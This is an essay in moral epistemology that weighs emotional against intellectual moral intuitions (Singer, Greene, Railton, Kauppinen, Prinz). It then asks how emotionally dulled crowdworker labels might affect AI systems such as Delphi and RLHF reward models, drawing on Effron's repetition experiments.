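Peter Singer pointed out that for most of our evolutionary history, people could harm each other only at close quarters, by hitting, pushing or strangling. It would not be surprising if we evolved a strong aversion to such violence but no similar aversion to throwing a switch. Singer saw no moral difference between killing in a way that was possible a million years ago and killing in a way that became possible only recently. Greene similarly argued that gut reactions produce the verdict against pushing, and that philosophers such as Kant then invented justifications for such verdicts.

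These are debunking arguments, which try to discredit a belief by explaining where it came from. They appeal to Sinnott-Armstrong's defeater about unreliable sources, the one that Kauppinen doesn't separately answer. Applied to the footbridge, the argument is roughly this:

1. The push seems wrong to us because it involves close physical violence.
2. Whether a killing involves close physical violence makes no moral difference.
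3. So the push's seeming wrong is no evidence that it is wrong.

Selim Berker replied in 2009 that the argument depends mainly on its second premise, which doesn't come from brain scans or evolutionary theory. Singer and Greene accept that premise because it seems true to them when they think about it, so they rely on one moral intuition to discredit another.

Singer could drop the second premise and say that we should distrust any response that evolution gave us. But evolution presumably also shaped our sympathy for the five workmen, so this argument would count against the utilitarian verdict too. Singer answers that our belief that five deaths are worse than one is a rational intuition, not an evolved reaction. He would need to show this, since creatures who cared about the survival of their group might also have evolved to prefer fewer deaths.

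The first premise is also too simple. In 2009, Greene and his colleagues found that the effect of personal force on people's verdicts depends on whether the agent intends the harm. The horror may therefore be a response to using a man as a means, which many people think matters morally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Guy Kahane argues that automatic and controlled thinking correspond to intuitive and counterintuitive judgments, rather than to rules against harm and utilitarian conclusions. For example, a person who follows a rule against lying when a small lie would spare somebody great pain may have to resist a gut reaction.

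Debunking works better when it identifies a particular influence that we can see is irrelevant. If a woman learned that the push horrified her when she pictured using her hands but not when she pictured using a pole, she would have a good reason to distrust her horror. Upbringing can provide similar reasons. The man whose parents taught him that working on Sundays is wrong can ask whether it seems wrong to people who grew up differently. This comparison is harder to make for a response that all humans inherited.

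### Railton on training an emotion

Peter Railton is more optimistic about where our emotional responses come from. He argues that the affective system, which produces feelings, learns from experience. Laboratory rats that explore a maze learn which routes are likely to lead to rewards, and he thinks our feelings adjust to harms, benefits and risks in a similar way. An impression that pushing is wrong might then reflect a great deal of learning that the person can't put into words.

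John Allman and Jim Woodward make a related comparison with experienced nurses. A nurse sees many sick babies, tries various treatments and finds out whether each baby gets better. Eventually she can tell at once that a baby is seriously ill, even if she can't say how she knows. Allman and Woodward think we can train our moral emotions in much the same way.

But the nurse gets clear feedback, since the baby gets worse if she gives the wrong treatment. Nothing so obvious happens when somebody makes a mistaken moral judgment. Railton suggests that empathy can provide feedback because it lets us feel the effects of our actions on other people. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes the objection that learning that people suffer from what we did or disapprove of it isn't the same as learning that their disapproval is merited. A boy who grows up among slave-owners may become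 very good at sensing what they will disapprove of, and his conscience may get worse as a result.

Railton can reply that suffering is itself morally important, so someone who learns to sense it learns to detect at least one thing that matters. This is plausible, but we must already know that suffering matters before we can count that training as moral training. *Taking the Perceptual Analogy Seriously* finds the same pattern in objections by Brady and András Szigeti. They grant that emotions are useful for moral knowledge in some way, but argue that they could be so only if we had some other way of knowing what is valuable.

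An emotion may need training, as well as reliability, to justify a belief. Imagine a man who has accurate hunches about where the president is but no idea why they are accurate. Many philosophers doubt that the hunches justify his beliefs. Harrison (2021), in *Affective justification*, thinks such examples are a problem for the view that an emotion justifies a belief simply by being reliable. She argues that the person must have developed an emotional competence through learning. If she is right, horror that we evolved to feel without learning might not justify any belief, even if it were accurate.

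### Do intellectual seemings fare better?

Most objections to emotional intuitions also apply to Huemer's intellectual seemings, though critics of emotion often assume that an intellectual insight would be better evidence.

An intellectual seeming that pushing is wrong could also be partial or depend on the wording of the case, and people would still disagree about it. Brady's point about asking for reasons applies too, since it is natural to ask why punishing an innocent man is wrong. We are less likely to ask why nothing can be both blue and yellow all over. This suggests that the demand for reasons has at least as much to do with morality as with emotion.

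Brogaard and Chudnoff's standard is also hard for an intellectual seeming to meet. Someone who follows a simple proof may seem to be aware of what makes its conclusion true. It is less clear that she is aware of what makes pushing wrong, though Chudnoff has proposed that we can perceive wrongness intellectually. Wedgwood's objection is more serious for intellectualists who think that moral facts are non-natural, because such facts presumably can't cause our intuitions. Kauppinen similarly says that these intellectualists must explain why our thoughts match facts we have no causal contact with.

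Evolution and upbringing could have shaped intellectual seemings as well. Calm, abstract intuitions can also be wrong, which makes Singer's trust in rational intuitions less reassuring. For instance, many people have the intuition that for any condition there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. Bertrand Russell showed that this leads to a contradiction. (The set of all sets that are not members of themselves would be a member of itself if and only if it were not.) The original claim still seems true to many philosophers who know the proof.

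Intellectual seemings have the advantage that anger or a bad mood is less likely to distort them. But if wrongness depends on our emotional responses, a purely intellectual seeming may be less closely connected to the facts about wrongness than an emotional intuition is.

### If wrongness depends on how we respond

A thermometer is useful only if its readings match the temperature, and we can check this against other instruments. If wrongness is independent of our responses, we need a similar reason to think that horror matches wrongness. Tappolet faces this demand because she thinks values are independent of us. J. Adam Carter suggests that an emotional response must come from a skill, a disposition to get things right in suitable circumstances.

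If wrongness is response-dependent, it is easier to explain why our emotions would match it. On Prinz's theory, an act is wrong relative to a person if she has a sentiment of disapproval towards it. Her anger is then excellent evidence that the act is wrong relative to her, if it comes from that sentiment and not from something irrelevant, such as a bad smell. But this makes moral knowledge suspiciously easy to get, because a bigot whose anger at mixed marriages expresses his real values would know that they are wrong relative to him.

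Kauppinen proposes defining an act as wrong if anyone at the common point of view would endorse disapproving of it. On this definition, disapproval felt from that point of view has a privileged connection to wrongness, because it is the same kind of response that fixes the moral facts. But no one person is an authority, because if Nina and a stranger are both at the common point of view, the stranger's response is as good a sample as hers of how people respond from there.

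Francis Hutcheson considered the worry that our moral sense might be in a bad state, "as a sickly palate may dislike grateful food". It seems that we would need reason to tell us what is right before we could know whether the sense was healthy. He replied that we correct our judgments of colour by working out which conditions are good for seeing colours and looking again, not by reasoning alone. This works for colours because we largely agree about what good light is. But people who disagree about the push may also disagree about whether imagining the man's terror clarifies or distorts their judgment.

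### A felt verdict, a calm verdict and a report

Suppose three colleagues know exactly what Karl did. Nina is indignant. Omar has sat on disciplinary panels for 20 years and no longer feels anything about such cases, but it strikes him at once that Karl acted wrongly. Ruth has never felt moral anger or guilt, but she has learned what kinds of act people condemn, and on that basis she says that Karl acted wrongly.

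Ruth is like a colour-blind man who reports that a tomato is red because he has read the label. His report may well be true, and in poor light it may be more reliable than other people's eyesight. But he can't check the label by looking at the tomato, so his report is only as reliable as the label. If Ruth learned about morality from people with bad values, she will repeat their mistakes and won't have feelings of her own to make her doubt them.

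The main theories would give these verdicts roughly the following weights:

| Theory | Nina's felt verdict | Omar's calm verdict | Ruth's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kauppinen | The most, if she is at the common point of view | Less, because he has only an inclination to believe | As much as her sources deserve |
| Prinz | High, as evidence of what is wrong relative to her | High, if he still has the sentiment | Evidence only of what others disapprove of |
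| Neo-sentimentalism | Depends on whether she has good reason to think anger fits | The same as Nina's, if his reasons are as good | The same again, if she can tell what merits anger |
| Huemer | Depends on the intellectual seeming, not the anger | The same as Nina's, or more if anger biases her | Testimony, unless the act also seems wrong to her |
| Brady | Her anger prompts her to look for reasons | As good as his reasons | As good as her reasons |
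| Singer and Greene | Suspect, if it is only a gut reaction | Better, if it comes from reasoning | Better, if she reasons and doesn't just repeat others |

Kauppinen's ranking holds only if other things are equal. If Nina is Tom's closest friend, her partiality is a reason to doubt her indignation, and Omar's verdict may deserve more trust. Omar also remembers many cases that once made him angry, so some of the evidence behind his calm verdict may be emotional.

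The comparison with colour also favours sentimentalism from the start. A blind carpenter can measure a table as accurately as a sighted one, because length is not tied to any one sense. If wrongness is more like length than like colour, Ruth might be able to work out that Karl acted wrongly from what she knows about promises, trust and harm, without relying on what other people feel. If wrongness is more like colour, she must rely on someone's emotional responses at some point, even if she has an excellent method for predicting them.

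*Why are emotions epistemically indispensable?* (2022) argues that we may need emotions to know about some important values, even if emotions do not justify beliefs by making us aware of those values.

Many people would feel uneasy about someone who simply took Ruth's word that Karl acted wrongly, even if her sources are good, but not about someone who took an accountant's word on tax. Guy Fletcher attributes the unease to the difficulty of acquiring a moral sentiment from testimony alone. Laura Frances Callahan replies that it would be even more alarming if someone became passionate about a moral question merely because of what another person had said.

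Another explanation is that testimony can give us moral knowledge without moral understanding. Alison Hills thinks that understanding why an act is wrong means being able to grasp and explain what makes it wrong, and what would have to change for it to be right. Ruth could have this ability, and might explain that Karl betrayed a confidence for his own gain, and that he would have done nothing wrong if Tom had asked him to speak to the manager. Callahan thinks that full understanding also requires fitting emotions and a willingness to act, so on her view Ruth could know that Karl acted wrongly and explain why without fully understanding it.

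## AI systems trained on moral verdicts given without feeling

AI developers train some systems on moral verdicts from people paid to judge short descriptions of acts. A rater who has judged hundreds of acts may come to resemble Omar, who no longer feels anything about cases like Karl's. Other raters may resemble Ruth, who knows only what people condemn. In either case, the systems would learn from verdicts given without feeling, and theories of moral judgment disagree about the value of such verdicts.

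Moral verdicts enter training in two main ways. Developers can collect descriptions of acts with labels such as "wrong" or "okay" and train a system to predict the label for a new act. They can also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters compare two replies from a language model and pick the better one. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences, and then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its replies highly. Raters can give moral verdicts without being asked to, as when they reject a reply because it is cruel.

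### The Delphi project

Delphi is a research system that predicts moral judgments. It answers "it's wrong" to "killing a bear" and "it's okay" to "killing a bear to save a child". In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, as 1.7 million judgments, mainly from educated, white crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks) in the United States. According to *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), all the source datasets took at least some of their material from the website Reddit and relied on workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) adds that, for some sources, nothing more is known about the workers.

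People gave far fewer than 1.7 million verdicts. About 1.5 million of the judgments come from the Social Chemistry dataset, for which workers supplied rules of thumb such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others". Jiang and colleagues used templates to make more examples from these rules. They reversed this one to "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and trained Delphi to disagree with it. They also turned statements into questions and varied the punctuation.

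For another source, Moral Stories, workers wrote seven-sentence stories that included a moral and an immoral action, rather than reacting to a case. A worker who has to invent an immoral action starts with the label and looks for an act to match it. The wording of Delphi's answers is also a poor guide to anyone's feelings, because Jiang and colleagues took the wording for two of the sources from lists they had written themselves.

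Delphi's answers matched the workers' labels on 92.8% of examples it had not seen before, so it reproduces those labels well, whatever the workers felt. According to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), an early paper on the project, the Norm Bank kept the workers' judgments unchanged. Jiang and colleagues had no direct access to the original workers, so they could not ask them about their feelings.

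### What raters feel

A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that recorded raters' emotions while they labelled moral or harmful content. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (Kumar and Jurgens, 2025) comes closest, with a dataset of moral dilemmas in six languages. People rated from 1 to 5 how much emotion and other factors had contributed to each decision, and named the emotions involved. But they did this only after deciding, and the main question, "Which action would you choose?", is about choice, not wrongness. Each person also considered only seven dilemmas, probably too few to dull their feelings. Kumar and Jurgens gave other people 30 dilemmas each but did not ask them about emotion.

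Other researchers have measured raters' traits or attitudes. The five raters for *MFTCXplain* (2025), a dataset about morality and hate speech, filled in psychological questionnaires before they began. In *Who and What?* (2026), raters who wanted a post removed rated it as more toxic than raters who thought it was fine to see. But someone can want a post removed without being angry about it.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out that RLHF datasets usually include no direct measure of a rater's state and no record of her workload or what she has already read (*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*). This matters because some raters do the work for a long time. For *Directed Social Regard* (2026), four temporary workers labelled potentially toxic texts for about 20 hours a week over eight weeks. The researchers obtained special ethical approval because reading the texts might harm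 the workers' mental health. Such work might distress raters instead of numbing them, and we can't tell which without measurements.

### Reading about the same wrong repeatedly

Effron (2022), in *The Moral Repetition Effect*, ran seven experiments with 3,301 people and found that they judged a wrong less severely if they had read the same description before. Repetition also weakened their negative feelings about the wrong, and weaker feelings were associated with milder verdicts.

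In *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023) tested this in daily life. They sent 607 Mechanical Turk workers five news headlines a day by text message for 15 days. Eight of the headlines described invented wrongs, such as a flight attendant slapping a crying baby. On the sixteenth day, the workers rated how unethical these eight wrongs and eight new ones were, and how angry each made them, on scales from 0 to 100. By then they had seen the repeated headlines 2 to 16 times.

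The average rating was 79.40 for repeated wrongs and 80.85 for new ones. This difference is about half that in Effron's comparable laboratory experiments. Each further repetition had a smaller effect than the one before. In the researchers' statistical model, seeing a headline 16 times instead of once would lower its rating by only about 2.2 points.

Repetition lowered anger by about 2 points out of 100, which statistically accounted for 0.97 points, or roughly two thirds, of the fall in unethicality ratings. Seeing the acts as less unusual accounted for another 0.25 points. The workers thought the repeated headlines slightly more likely to be true, so disbelief does not explain their leniency.

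Pillai and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of analysis can't prove that weaker anger caused the milder verdicts. People rated both in the same survey, and thinking an act less wrong may have made them less angry about it. But Effron found that the repetition effect disappeared when he told people to base their judgments on reason, not emotion, which would be surprising if emotion played no part.

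These experiments are more useful to sentimentalists than the ones with bad smells, because the anger was about the act being judged. Rereading a headline also gives people no obvious new reason to judge the act less harshly, whereas telling themselves that nobody got hurt does. The results partly answer Millgram's point that we don't think homelessness is less wrong when it stops outraging us, since people do seem to judge a familiar wrong slightly more leniently. However, participants were still almost as angry about repeated wrongs as about new ones, so the experiments don't show how people judge when they feel nothing.

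Verdicts can also stay harsh while feelings weaken. In *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, Brady and Effron (2025) ran five experiments in which 3,939 people learned of corporate wrongs from several news outlets or social media users. In one experiment, each repeated wrong was shown with more than a million negative reactions. Repetition still dulled people's feelings but no longer made their verdicts milder. Perhaps knowing that so many others condemned the act made up for their own weaker anger. If so, a label could stay the same while the rater moves from Nina's position towards Ruth's.

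### From these experiments to raters

None of these people were labelling data for an AI system, so applying the results to raters is an inference. That inference has some support because Pillai and colleagues recruited from the same platform as Delphi's sources. The effect also occurs when the wording varies. In one experiment in the supplement to *Affective And Cognitive Underpinnings of Moral Condemnation*, 1,003 people read headlines about the same wrong from different outlets, and repetition lowered their ratings by 1.87 points.

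But raters usually read about many different thefts and lies, while these experiments repeated the same ones. We would need another experiment to learn whether reading about 20 thefts makes a new theft seem less wrong. A drop from 81 to 79 would also rarely change a label from "wrong" to "okay", unless the act was already borderline.

Even a small shift could affect a system if it went in the same direction for most raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk explain how, though they offer this as a hypothesis and have no data from raters. RLHF developers commonly assume that a rater's chance of preferring reply A to reply B depends on the difference between the scores she would give them:

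chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Here a and b are her scores for the two replies. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk let these scores depend on her state at the time. In an invented example, a fresh rater gives a kind reply a score of 1 and a cruel reply a score of −1. The difference is 2, so she prefers the kind reply 88% of the time. After weeks of work, cruelty bothers her less and she gives the cruel reply a 0. The difference is now 1, so she prefers the kind reply only 73% of the time. If half the labels come from raters in each state, the kind reply wins about 81% of the comparisons, and the reward model learns a difference of about 1.4 instead of 2.

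Collecting more labels from the same mixture would not help, because it would only make the estimate of 1.4 more precise. But if both replies were equally cruel and the rater minded both less, the difference between her scores would stay the same, so her dulled feelings would do no harm.

### What the theories imply for unfelt labels

If a rater feels nothing when she labels "reading your sister's diary" as wrong, Prinz's account implies that her label is not strictly a moral judgment. If she has a lasting sentiment against invading people's privacy, she is reporting that sentiment, and her label is a good guide to what is wrong relative to her. Otherwise, she is only reporting what people around her condemn. The label looks the same in the dataset either way. Combining labels from different raters creates a further problem for Prinz, because if their sentiments differ, the majority's label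 may be false relative to many of them.

Kauppinen can say that the label expresses a moral belief. The rater may hold it because of an intuitive attraction, which comes from a sentiment that would have made her indignant on another day. The label then supports the verdict less strongly than a felt intuition would. But she knows neither sister, so she already meets one requirement of the common point of view. Weak attractions in thousands of raters might also add up to good evidence if their mistakes are independent. If the work dulls all the raters in the same way, their agreement is much weaker evidence.

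A neo-sentimentalist would ask whether the rater had good reason to think anger would be fitting. She can judge this soundly while bored, but she may have clicked "wrong" without considering why somebody might read the diary, for instance because the sister had gone missing. The four-word description doesn't give the reason, and a neo-sentimentalist would consider this missing information a bigger problem than the missing anger. The two problems may be connected, though, if Brady is right that emotions keep our attention on the facts that matter.

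For intellectualists such as Huemer, the rater's lack of feeling doesn't matter as long as reading the diary still seems wrong to her when she thinks about it. Her label may even be better if anger would have biased it. Intellectualists could cite Effron, who describes his results as showing a bias caused by relying on emotion. But the results don't show which verdict was mistaken. Anger may have made people too harsh about wrongs that were new to them, or repetition may have made them too lenient about familiar ones. Intellectualists should also worry about a rater who is so tired that nothing seems wrong to her and who just clicks the usual answer.

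### Comparing felt and unfelt labels

To tell these accounts apart, researchers could collect labels given with and without feeling for the same items. They could randomly assign raters to judge an item either at the start of a job or after hundreds of similar items, and ask how they felt about it. The questions should cover more than anger, since *Moral anger, disgust, but also sadness* (Vives and Thébault Guiochon, 2026) found that people who focused on the victim of a wrong often felt sad. Raters should also do a non-moral task, such as marking spelling mistakes. If they got worse at that too, tiredness could explain the change in their moral labels.

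The theories suggest different things to look for:

- If unfelt labels report stored attitudes, as Prinz thinks, they should match felt labels for familiar acts such as stealing and differ more for unfamiliar ones.
- If they report convention, they should closely follow the rater's answer to a separate question about what most people would say, even where her felt verdicts depart from it.
- If they come from Kauppinen's weaker attractions, raters should be less confident in them and change them more easily, even when the verdict is the same.
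- If neo-sentimentalists are right that unfelt labels can be sound judgments of fit, their quality should depend on whether the rater noticed the relevant facts, and feeling should make little further difference.
- If feeling mainly causes bias, as an intellectualist might expect, unfelt labels should depend less on irrelevant details, such as whether the victim is good-looking.

These results would not settle the dispute, because each side could adjust its account to fit them. If labels given with feeling differed from those given without it, the difference would not show which were correct. Both kinds of label would also be about written cases, which people may judge differently from real ones.

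### Whether the system itself has to feel

A system trained only on verdicts that people felt could still feel nothing itself, so whether it can make moral judgments is a separate question. The main argument against is that moral judgments consist partly of emotions, as Prinz thinks. Delphi's "it's wrong" would then be only a prediction of what people would say, and Jiang and colleagues present it as no more than that. The main argument in favor is that a moral judgment is a belief about which acts break a rule or merit anger, and the bored auditor has such a belief without feeling anything. A system that applied moral considerations to new cases, and changed its verdicts for good reasons, might judge in the same way. A sentimentalist can reply that the auditor has been angry about fraud before and the system never has. Jiang and colleagues also report that Delphi makes mistakes people rarely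 make, with queries such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs", though the cause could be poor reasoning rather than a lack of horror. James Moor's division of machines into four levels of morality, which Czyszczoń (2025) reconsiders for the purposes of European regulation, offers a middle position. It separates "explicit" ethical agents, which can reason about ethics, from "full" ones, which Moor thought must also be conscious.
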